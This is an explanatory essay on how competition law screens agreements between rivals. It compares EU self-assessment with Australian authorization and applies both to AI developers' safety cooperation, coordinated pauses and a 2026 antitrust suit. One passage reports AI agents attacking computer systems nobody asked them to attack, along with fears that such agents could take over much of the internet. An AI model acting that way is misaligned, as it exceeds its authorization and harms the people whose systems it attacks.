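# Screening agreements between competitors: advance authorization with public consultation versus self-assessment

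## Why agreements between competitors are screened, and two ways of doing it

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits agreements between competing firms that restrict competition, but exempts those that do more good than harm. Someone has to decide which agreements qualify. In the European Union, the firms decide for themselves and can be held liable later if they are wrong. In Australia, they can ask the national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to approve an agreement before it starts. The ACCC consults the public before deciding.

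### The harm in agreements between rivals

Competition protects customers because each firm has to guess what the others will do. A bakery that raises its prices risks losing customers to the bakery across the street. If the two owners agree to raise prices together, that risk disappears and customers pay more, probably without knowing why.

The ACCC defines a cartel as a group of independent businesses that agree to act together instead of competing. The members may fix prices, divide up customers or territories, rig bids for contracts or limit output. They need no written contract, since an informal understanding can be enough. In one of the regulator's examples, some local builders fix prices by agreeing at the pub to raise their hourly rates for a trial period. A builder who sees a competitor's new rate and decides alone to match it has probably done nothing illegal. Because the offense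 is the agreement, a regulator needs to know what the firms communicated to each other as well as what they charged.

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit the amount or type of goods or services available. A firm may cut its own production when demand falls, but it may not agree with a rival that both will. The resulting scarcity pushes prices up even if the competitors never discuss prices. According to the online reference work Australian Competition Law, Australian law treats a clause on prices as cartel conduct if it has either the purpose or the effect of fixing them. A clause on output is cartel conduct only if its purpose is to restrict output.

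Rivals can also weaken competition just by sharing commercially sensitive information that they would normally keep to themselves, such as planned prices, costs or launch dates. Even without an agreement, they no longer have to guess what the others plan to do. EU law can treat such an exchange as a "concerted practice". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) describe this as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The firms must also have acted on it in the market. The exchange can also harm competitors outside it, because they have to make decisions with less information than the participants.

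The worst conduct is illegal per se, meaning that the law prohibits it outright, in the ACCC's words "regardless of its effect on competition". In Australia this includes cartel conduct, and individuals who take part can go to prison for up to ten years. The builders therefore could not defend themselves by showing that their trial period changed nobody's bill. Many other agreements break Australian law only if they substantially lessen competition. The nearest EU equivalent to per se illegality is a restriction "by object", an agreement so harmful by its nature that the authority need not examine its effects. To decide whether an agreement is a restriction by object, the European Commission looks at its content, its objectives and its economic and legal context. Bad intentions are relevant, but the Commission can make the finding without them.

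### Why the law permits some of them

Firms that compete often have good reasons to work together. They can share the risk of an expensive project or pool what they know, and the European Commission accepts that this can bring better products to market sooner. Cooperation can also relieve a shortage. Some problems are hard for a firm to tackle alone, because a firm that pays to fix them loses business to competitors that don't. The ACCC has approved joint purchases of renewable energy, for instance, and a voluntary code on working conditions in supply chains. In 2024, about a third of the applications on which it released decisions claimed environmental benefits.

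An exemption makes such cooperation lawful by lifting the prohibition from an agreement that would, or might, otherwise break it. The ACCC exempts conduct that has a net public benefit. Conduct outside the per se prohibitions can also qualify if it would not substantially lessen competition. In the EU, an agreement must meet the four conditions in Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both systems also exempt whole categories of agreement, so firms inside a category need no individual treatment.

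Conduct that is illegal per se can still be exempted. The ACCC can authorize cartel conduct if the public benefit is large enough, and under EU law any agreement that restricts competition can be exempt if it meets the conditions in Article 101(3). A worthy aim is not enough, and neither is a minister's support. The European Commission says that firms remain subject to Article 101 when public authorities merely encourage them to cooperate. Article 101 stops applying only where the law requires the conduct or leaves the firms no room to compete.

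### Collusive side effects

Useful cooperation and collusion can happen in the same meeting. The European Commission warns that firms that share sensitive information for a legitimate project become more likely to coordinate "within or outside the field of the cooperation". If an agreement with a public purpose restricts competition more than that purpose requires, the extra restriction is a collusive side effect.

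Suppose five makers of electric heaters respond to a series of house fires by agreeing on a safety standard that requires every new heater to have a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. Their engineers meet once a month to draft the standard, and naturally they discuss how long each firm will need to fit the switch. By the third meeting, all five know when the others' new models will be ready, and they agree to launch on the first of October. One firm could have had the safer heater in the shops by June. It now waits, and the other four sell their old models through the summer without competing with it. The switch prevents fires, but the common launch date keeps it off the market for four months and has no safety benefit.

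The case is harder if the five also agree to stop selling heaters without the switch after October. This too restricts output, since it limits the type of goods available, but the safety goal may well require it, because a firm that kept selling the cheaper, more dangerous heater could undercut the rest. Someone has to judge how much restriction the goal requires, which takes some knowledge of heaters as well as law. Agreements between AI developers to hold back dangerous models raise the same difficulty more sharply, because they are meant to restrict output.

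An agreement can have a collusive side effect without anyone intending it. Some firms do use a public purpose as cover, and *7 takeaways for businesses from the ACCC's draft guide*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports that the ACCC is alert to what it calls a "green veneer" on anti-competitive conduct. But the heater engineers may have thought of a shared date as simply good organization. The standard itself can have other effects. If the switch is expensive, a larger part of every heater's cost becomes the same for all five makers, and the European Commission lists common costs among the things that make prices easier to coordinate. The standard may also shut out a sixth maker whose heaters cannot take the switch.

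Some of these effects are easier for an outsider to find than others. An expert who read the standard might well notice the problem with costs or the sixth maker. But the document doesn't mention the launch date, so to find it a reviewer would need the meeting minutes, a witness, or a retailer who wondered why five competitors had all booked shelf space for the same week.

### Control before and control after

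Ex ante control is review before an agreement operates. Ex post control is enforcement once it has begun.

An authority that investigates an agreement after it takes effect has better evidence than one that reviews it in advance, because the firms have by then set prices, launched products and written emails about it. The ACCC can compel people to produce documents and testify, and it can get warrants to search company offices and the homes of company officers. The federal police can tap phones on its behalf. It also offers immunity to the first cartel member that reports the others. An authority working this way can investigate only the agreements that somebody has reason to suspect.

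Its weakness is delay. EU investigations of anti-competitive agreements and abuses of dominance last five years on average, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). The Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on reforms that would shorten them. A ruling on an agreement about one summer's heaters could come years after that summer. The prospect of a fine does have some effect in advance, since a nervous company lawyer may strike the launch date from the agenda, but only if the lawyer hears about it.

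Review beforehand can prevent harm, but the reviewer must decide before the firms act, using a description of what they intend and a prediction of what will follow. It also delays harmless agreements. If the heater makers had to wait six months for permission to fit a safety switch, people whose heaters tipped over in the meantime would go without its protection.

### The two systems

The EU has used self-assessment since 1 May 2004, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets the Article 101(3) conditions and unlawful if it does not, with no prior decision needed in either case. The firms and their lawyers therefore make the judgment from their own information, and they need not tell anyone. The Commission, the EU's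 executive and central competition authority, argues in the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) that firms are generally well placed to do this because they are close to the facts and have plenty of published guidance. But their conclusion binds nobody, and the Commission, a national authority or a court may disagree years later, in which case the agreement is void and the firms may face fines. A firm with a novel question can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, which is a non-binding written statement, but it has no right to receive one. Such letters are rare, and Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* remarks that informal guidance had long seemed dead before the Commission revived it in 2025.

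Australia's alternative is authorization (the ACCC spells it "authorisation"), in which the regulator approves described conduct in advance and protects it from competition law for a set period. One of the firms applies on behalf of all, or an industry association applies for its members. The ACCC puts the application, without the confidential parts, on an online public register and consults interested parties, meaning anyone outside the agreement who makes a submission, such as a customer, a rival or a campaign group. It issues a draft decision, invites comments, and has six months to finish, or up to twelve if the applicant agrees. The legal effect is much stronger than that of a guidance letter. Under section 88 of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*, in Australian Competition Law's edition, the prohibitions that the authorization names do not apply to the conduct it describes,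 as long as the firms keep to any conditions. The ordinary procedure cannot protect anything the firms did before the decision or left out of the description, so heater makers with an authorization for the switch alone would have no cover for the launch date. *Cooperation in a Crisis* (Mallesons, 2026) describes a faster route, available since May 2026 for officially declared crises, that skips the standard consultation.

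In practice the two systems overlap, because authorization is voluntary. Australian firms first assess their own risk and decide whether to seek an exemption, and the ACCC does not advise them on whether a plan would break the law. Firms that misjudge the risk face the same kind of investigation afterwards as European firms.

The burden of proof is similar as well. In an EU case the authority or claimant must first prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the firm must then prove that it meets the Article 101(3) conditions. Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification* explains that in Australia the applicant has to show that its conduct passes the test. An Australian applicant has to make its case at the outset, where its customers and rivals can read it and object, while a European firm may never have to make its case unless somebody complains or an authority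 decides to investigate.

This could matter a great deal for the heater makers, or not at all. A retailer who read their application on the public register might ask about October. But if the application described only a switch, the retailer might have nothing to ask about. The firms might also never have applied. Under self-assessment, the outcome depends mostly on how much the firms' own lawyers find out and what they do about it. Comparing the two systems means asking which one reveals a collusive side effect before the agreement takes effect, how much delay and expense that involves, and how many useful agreements firms decide not to make as a result.

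## AI safety agreements and how they could restrict competition

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, face the same problem as the heater makers. A developer that holds a model back for another month of safety tests risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A faulty heater can burn down a house, but AI researchers worry about harm on a larger scale, from models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons and from models that escape human control.

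Cooperation could ease this pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys the agreements developers could make and the US antitrust problems each might raise. Developers could test each other's models, tell each other about accidents, adopt common standards, pool computing power, or jointly pause work when a model proves dangerous. Developers already do some of this. The coordinated pause is still a proposal, although the plaintiffs in a September 2026 lawsuit say four developers have already agreed to slow down.

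### What developers do together now, and what they might do

In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only publicly available models. Felstead considers this limit a possible weakness and hopes for deeper collaboration, but it also made the exercise fairly harmless to competition. Engineers who test a rival's unreleased model learn what the rival is about to sell, and they can probably guess when, even if nobody tells them the release date.

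Sharing incident reports carries a similar risk. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Very few details of how it works are public. Felstead wants developers to tell each other about safety failures and near misses so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. A developer might usefully report that its model failed a test and explain how it fixed the fault. If it adds that the release will slip from March to June, competitors know that they can take their time with their own releases. Competitors rarely need the date to fix the same fault in their own models, so developers could leave it out. But outsiders who cannot see the reports cannot check that they did.

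Loose common standards exist. In September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

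Standards can exclude rivals. A company with billions in revenue can pay for outside auditors more easily than a start-up. A start-up can ignore the accord while it is voluntary, at least until customers begin to insist on it. But the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Rules that the largest developers had found acceptable could then apply to competitors with much less money.

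Felstead proposes that developers pool computing power but gives no example of any doing so. Pooling is meant to let small developers run safety tests they could not otherwise afford, and to keep large ones from cutting tests when chips are scarce. Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time, so a shared schedule might show each participant when the others were preparing a new one. Felstead also proposes that developers jointly build models for use in safety testing.

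Close cooperation of any kind could lead developers to divide the market. In one of Felstead's hypothetical cases, two leading developers agree that one will serve only businesses and the other only consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. In another, they agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford to keep doing safety research. US courts could condemn either agreement without considering the reasons for it.

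Developers could drop the release date, the price floor or the division of customers and still have a safety agreement, but a coordinated pause is itself an output restriction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause the training of powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust, since no developer could be confident that the others would follow.

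### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed plan comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Felstead summarizes in five steps:

1. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
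3. The other developers learn of the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research, even if their own models have passed every test.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if certain safety thresholds are reached.

The plan leaves open several choices that affect competition, including what counts as a "similar" model. If a chemistry model fails a test on nerve agents, a narrow definition might stop work only on other models trained for chemistry, while a broad one might also stop work on a rival's programming assistant. Competitors also learn from the notice of a failure how far the developer had got. If all developers must restart together, one that fixed the problem in two weeks will wait for one that needs three months, much as the heater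 maker with the safer model waited for October.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers comply. Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment and each decides for itself whether to pause. The only pressure to do so comes from the public.

In the mutual auditor version, each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all their models. The developers have no contract with each other. Each promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed.

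A pausing agreement is a contract among developers to hire a third party to run the evaluations, notify each other of failures, and pause certain research and development until the safety thresholds are met. Alternatively, a law or regulation could require developers to pause.

### Legal risk and commitment

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that are "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Price fixing, market division and output restrictions are usually illegal per se, without this weighing. If a court classifies a coordinated pause in AI development as one of these, it will not consider whether the pause improved safety.

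Felstead finds little legal risk in voluntary pausing because the offense requires an agreement. Courts have refused to find a violation when a few large firms only watch and follow one another. But one developer pausing alone would accomplish little. In a 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic predicted that a unilateral pause would change which company led without creating the wider public deliberation that Anthropic wanted.

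The mutual auditor version is riskier. Although the developers have no contract with each other, one company's failed test still restricts another's output. Felstead thinks they would at least have an argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion. He draws on *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, an American college sports case in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams cannot offer a game without first agreeing on some rules. AI developers would have to persuade a judge that their industry is similar, which seems hard because they have been selling models for years without any agreement to pause.

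An agreement to pause development carries the greatest risk of per se treatment, because the developers promise each other to reduce supply. Developers that pause because the law requires it face no such risk, since obeying the law is not conspiring with competitors.

A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company could go from acting alone to making an agreement that might restrict competition. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people) before OpenAI does. Felstead reasons that OpenAI would be acting alone if it only stopped competing. But to assist a competitor, it would presumably need the competitor's consent, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output. The charter is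 so vague about what triggers the promise that this may never happen.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing the loosest version, because it would probably not hold. Every participant in a pause has a strong incentive to keep working in secret while the others stop. A serious pause therefore needs binding commitments, notices of failures, inspections and some penalty for leaving. Felstead points out that these features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A signed contract and inspection reports would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff.

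In one respect this makes a formal pause easier to police than the heater makers' launch date, which appeared in no document. An authority would easily find the pause but might miss a private understanding about who would release what afterwards.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not work as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead concedes that a court might treat an AI pause more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But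 bad engineering also endangers third parties, such as people who drive across a bridge, so the two cases may differ only in scale.

A company's lawyers also have to consider that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Private plaintiffs who win can collect treble damages, or three times their loss.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

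Until September 2026, the legal question was mostly hypothetical. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

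Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic would begin, alone if necessary, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei called this "pacing" and said that he did not mean a halt to training. His plan is therefore looser than Alaga and Schuett's, but developers that agreed to limit their pace would still be limiting output.

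Amodei expected legal difficulty. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The government would only have to allow the conversations, not join them.

The other companies responded the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Constantin noted that the EU had no comparable waiver to offer under self-assessment, and that nobody had asked it for one.

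Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework for safety but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

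In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that the four companies behind these products agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

They object that the four went ahead without an antitrust exemption. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for such an exemption. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

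The plaintiffs also use the waiver request against the companies, arguing that Amodei's question about legality proves the companies knew they were coordinating and that Altman's refusal to wait proves intent. But Altman may have meant that OpenAI could do the lawful parts immediately, such as admitting outside evaluators. Musk's three words are weak evidence of a contract. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it concerns contact between competitors, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without agreeing on a pace. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies did agree.

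None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19, when the case was one day old, so their defense was not yet known. No court had examined the allegations.

The federal government offered the developers little help with antitrust. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The accord that he and the companies signed at the end of the month was voluntary, so they could not use it to argue in an antitrust case that the law had required them to act.

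In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could let AI improve itself. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Congress enacted such limits, developers could follow them without making any agreement among themselves.

### Deterred safety work, and safety as cover

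People who favor more cooperation fear that companies will avoid useful safety work because they are unsure of the law. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what it could lawfully do with its competitors. Later that year the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead argues that uncertainty discourages companies even from projects they could defend successfully, because the defense might take years.

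The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it comes from the developers, who would benefit from looser rules. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement without one. Felstead himself thinks that most joint testing and incident sharing would survive a challenge. The fear is better founded for a pause, which the law treats more harshly. Since September, company lawyers have also been able to cite a class action filed six days after a chief executive published an essay.

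Critics fear that developers will use safety as cover for protecting their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* goes further and calls Amodei's fears convenient because acting on them would crush his competition.

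The leading developer has a commercial incentive to join an agreement to slow down, though it is hard to prove that this is its motive. If every developer slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and can spend less on defending it. Amodei presented something close to this as an advantage of his plan, writing that developers would gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a company to join, but a subscriber might reasonably ask why the leader's advantage should be part of a safety plan.

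Felstead takes both fears seriously. He opposes any general exemption for the industry and wants a narrow legal route for safety agreements, with conditions that stop companies from using it for ordinary collusion. Those conditions would have to restrain sincere companies as well as cynical ones. The plaintiffs in *Buist* do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and a developer that honestly fears its own models can still prefer a pace that suits its business.

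## How self-assessment works in the European Union

In the European Union, a lawyer for one of the firms is usually the first person to look for a collusive side effect. No outsider checks the lawyer's conclusion, and Regulation 1/2003, which introduced self-assessment, does not require the firm to write it down. Suppose one of the five heater makers is careful and asks its lawyer to review the plan for the tip-over switch before the engineers finish the standard.

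### Whether the agreement restricts competition

The lawyer begins with Article 101(1), which prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition within the EU. The five makers sell heaters in many countries, so the lawyer easily concludes that their agreement may affect trade between member states.

The common launch date looks like a restriction by object, and a competent lawyer would strike it out. The switch is harder to assess because the lawyer has to estimate what would happen in the market with and without the standard, including whether heaters would become noticeably more expensive and whether the sixth maker, whose heaters cannot take the switch, would have to stop selling. Minor effects do not count, and the Commission generally does not pursue an agreement between competitors that together hold 10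 percent of the market or less, unless the agreement restricts competition by object.

That percentage depends on how the lawyer defines the market. If people choose freely between portable electric heaters, gas heaters and heat pumps, the five makers may hold 8 percent of the market. If people don't, the five makers may hold 60 percent of a smaller market. Lawyers can disagree in good faith about which definition is right, but this lawyer's client would prefer the 8 percent figure.

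The lawyer also knows only what the engineers report. If they describe the switch but forget to mention the launch date, the firm gets a sound opinion on only half of its agreement. Retailers might know about the launch date, but they have no way of knowing that a lawyer is assessing the agreement, and they probably don't know it exists.

### Block exemptions and guidelines

An agreement that restricts competition may still fall under a block exemption, a regulation that makes a whole category of agreements lawful. Competitors can use the block exemption for joint research and development if together they hold no more than 25 percent of the market. With a few exceptions, it excludes agreements that limit output or sales. If the heater makers' combined share were within the limit, they could develop a switch together under this exemption. It would not cover a promise by them to stop selling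 their old heaters, or a promise by AI developers to hold back new AI models.

Firms that rely on a block exemption do not register the agreement or announce it, so outsiders learn nothing at this step either.

The Commission's guidelines cover some agreements that have no block exemption. Its 2023 guidelines on Article 101 contain a safe harbor for sustainability standards, in which competitors commit to common requirements on matters such as pollution or animal welfare. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to restrict competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

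- The procedure for developing it is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
- The participants do not force it on firms that want to stay out.
- Each participant remains free to go further than the standard requires.
- The participants exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Firms that did not take part have access to the result on equal terms.
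- Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants hold no more than 20 percent of any market it affects.

A firm that misses one of these has not necessarily broken the law. It has to go back to the ordinary assessment.

The requirement of an open procedure is the closest self-assessment comes to public consultation. If the sixth heater maker can attend the meetings, it may hear about the launch date, but it might be happy for everyone to launch late. Only competitors are entitled to take part, so the firms need not invite retailers, customers or campaign groups.

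The safe harbor does not cover AI agreements. The Commission wrote it for environmental and social goals, and a promise not to release a model would be hard to describe as a sustainability standard. The guidelines call for similar openness in ordinary technical standards, which might help developers agree on a common safety test but would not help them agree on a pause.

### The four conditions

If the agreement restricts competition and no block exemption covers it, the lawyer turns to Article 101(3). The agreement is lawful only if it meets all four of these conditions:

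1. It contributes to improving the production or distribution of goods, or to promoting technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It does not impose restrictions on the firms that are not indispensable to achieving these objectives.
4. It does not make it possible for the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

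To show a benefit, the heater makers would need evidence that the switch prevents fires, such as test results or accident statistics, rather than just a general wish for safer homes.

The consumers who must get a fair share are mainly the buyers in the affected market. If an agreement makes a heater safer but adds five euros to its price, buyers get a heater that is less likely to burn down their home, and their neighbors benefit too. Under the 2023 guidelines, firms can count such wider benefits only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the buyers and the buyers' own part of the benefit makes up for their loss.

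A collusive side effect should fail the indispensability condition. The makers can argue that they have to withdraw the old heaters together to avoid being undercut. They can't argue this for a shared launch date, since one firm could launch in June and the others could still fit the switch in October. Doing very well on one condition also doesn't make up for failing another, so the shared launch date would fail even if the agreement prevented many fires.

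The last condition concerns how much competition would remain. The five could agree on a switch and still compete on price, design and running costs, but probably not if they also agreed on a price for the switch.

Because firms bear the burden of proving that they meet these conditions, a careful firm collects its evidence in advance. It keeps test reports, cost estimates, and a note of the less restrictive plans it considered and why they would not work.

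Such a file can also hurt the firm. Under EU case law, the European Commission may not read a firm's confidential exchanges with independent European lawyers about its defense, but it may read what the firm's in-house lawyers write. If an in-house lawyer writes in an email that the October date looks like a cartel, investigators can use the email, so the firm has a reason to discuss its most serious doubts by telephone. Respondents raised the protection of lawyers' advice as an additional topic when the Commission consulted on revising Regulation 1/2003.

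### When the lawyer gets it wrong

An agreement that breaks Article 101(1) and does not meet the four conditions is automatically void, though the rest of a contract can remain in force if it makes sense without the unlawful clauses. Suppose the heater makers had agreed that anyone who sold old heaters after October would pay the others a penalty. If that clause broke Article 101, no court would enforce it, and a maker that regretted the deal could get out of it by arguing that it was illegal. AI developers would have the same difficulty enforcing the penalties that a serious pause needs.

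The Commission can fine each firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. National authorities can also impose fines.

Companies can be fined for an illegal agreement even if a lawyer told them it was legal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided this in 2013 in a case about Austrian freight forwarders, including Schenker, that had agreed on tariffs for years. A law firm had advised them that their arrangement was legal, and an Austrian court had accepted it as a "minor cartel" under national law. The Court held that neither the advice nor the Austrian decision could protect them from a fine.

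Customers can also sue in national courts. A 2014 EU directive entitles them to full compensation with interest, and they can usually claim all of it from any one of the participants. Unlike in the United States, they cannot claim treble damages. They don't have to wait for an authority to act, but few will have enough evidence until one does.

The lawyer's answer can also go out of date. An agreement is lawful only while it meets the four conditions, and the five-year limitation period for fines starts only when an infringement ends. If two of the heater makers merge, or a cheaper switch appears that would fit everyone's models, someone ought to redo the assessment, but nobody outside the firms would know whether they had.

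### Asking the Commission for a guidance letter

A firm that is unsure whether its agreement is lawful can ask the Commission for a guidance letter. The Commission published its first notice on these letters in 2004, when self-assessment began, but never issued a letter under it. In October 2022 it adopted a revised notice, which made letters somewhat easier to obtain, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*.

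Only firms that have made an agreement, or intend to make one, can request a letter about it, so customers and competitors outside the agreement cannot request one.

The question must be new, in that neither the case law nor published guidance answers it clearly enough. A public answer must also have some value beyond helping the firm that asked. In judging that value, the European Commission may consider how important the goods are economically, how much the firms are investing, whether others are likely to make similar agreements, and whether the agreement serves the Commission's own priorities. It normally refuses to answer if the same issue is before the Court of Justice, or if an authority or court in the EU is already dealing with the agreement. It does not answer hypothetical questions, but firms can ask about an agreement they have not yet put into effect if their plans are far enough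 advanced.

An AI safety agreement would probably count as new. Developers would need to send the Commission a fairly complete plan and the names of everyone taking part, rather than a general question about whether pauses are legal. The lawsuit against four developers in California would not prevent them from seeking guidance, since the Notice excludes only matters before authorities and courts in the EU.

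The applicant must give the Commission "full and exhaustive information", supporting documents, and its own view of whether the agreement is lawful. It marks anything it considers a business secret. Before submitting the request, it can talk to Commission officials informally and in confidence.

The Commission relies mostly on what the applicant provides. It may also look at public sources and discuss the request with national competition authorities. It can ask other parties for information only "in exceptional cases", and it chooses whom to ask. The Notice does not require the Commission to announce that it has received a request or to invite comments, so a retailer who knew about the October launch would have to volunteer that information without knowing about the request.

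The Commission publishes the letter after agreeing with the applicant on a version that protects business secrets. It has no deadline for issuing the letter, but it promises to use "best efforts" to tell the applicant within a reasonable time what it intends to do. If the Commission refuses to issue a letter, it informs the applicant in writing. The Notice does not provide for informing anyone else, so the public may never learn of a refused or withdrawn request.

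A guidance letter creates no rights or obligations and does not bind national authorities or courts, although they may take it into account. The Commission can change or revoke the letter, or investigate the same agreement later, for example after a complaint that raises new points. In principle, the Commission will not fine an applicant for anything done while relying on the letter in good faith, but customers can still sue for damages.

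The applicant loses even that concession if its information is materially wrong. The Commission can also keep the information and use it to open a case, even if the applicant withdraws its request. These rules should encourage honest applicants to be thorough, and a firm with a secret understanding about prices would be foolish to apply.

### The letters of July 2025

On July 9, 2025, the Commission issued its first two letters under the revised Notice. Both concerned transport.

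APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk shipping group, had asked about a plan to buy battery-electric straddle and shuttle carriers jointly with other port operators. Straddle and shuttle carriers lift containers and move them around a port, and most of those in Europe still run on diesel. Electric ones cost more, and one manufacturer's vehicles may not work with another's chargers (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The operators wanted to pool their future demand and set minimum technical specifications, which would lower the price and make the chargers compatible.

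The Commission found no problem under Article 101, provided the operators built certain safeguards into the agreement. The Commission based its answer mainly on information from APM Terminals, according to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications*. The answer applies for five years and only within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

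APM Terminals had filed its request in December 2024, so the answer took about seven months, a little longer than the six months the ACCC normally has for an authorization, including public consultation. On the day of the announcement, the Commission published only a press release. The public version of the letter followed on September 3, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). Manufacturers of port vehicles, who would now face some of their customers as a group, could therefore read the reasoning only eight weeks after the Commission had announced its answer.

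The other letter went to the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, formed by BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial company Thyssenkrupp. Its members want to negotiate together for licenses to standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use for its product to work with a technical standard such as 4G. Connected cars use many of these patents. The German competition authority had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025).

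Car makers that negotiate together as buyers can form a cartel, just as sellers can. The Commission set four conditions, which the patent news site ip fray lists in *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025). The group may negotiate only over standards that are not specific to the car industry. It must stay open to other car makers and suppliers, and patent holders must be free to refuse to negotiate with it. Members must limit the information they share with each other.

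This last condition is the most likely to prevent collusion on other matters, since car makers that discuss license fees might go on to discuss costs or future models. It was also the vaguest condition. The letter's text was not public on the day of the announcement, and ip fray found the limits on information largely unspecified.

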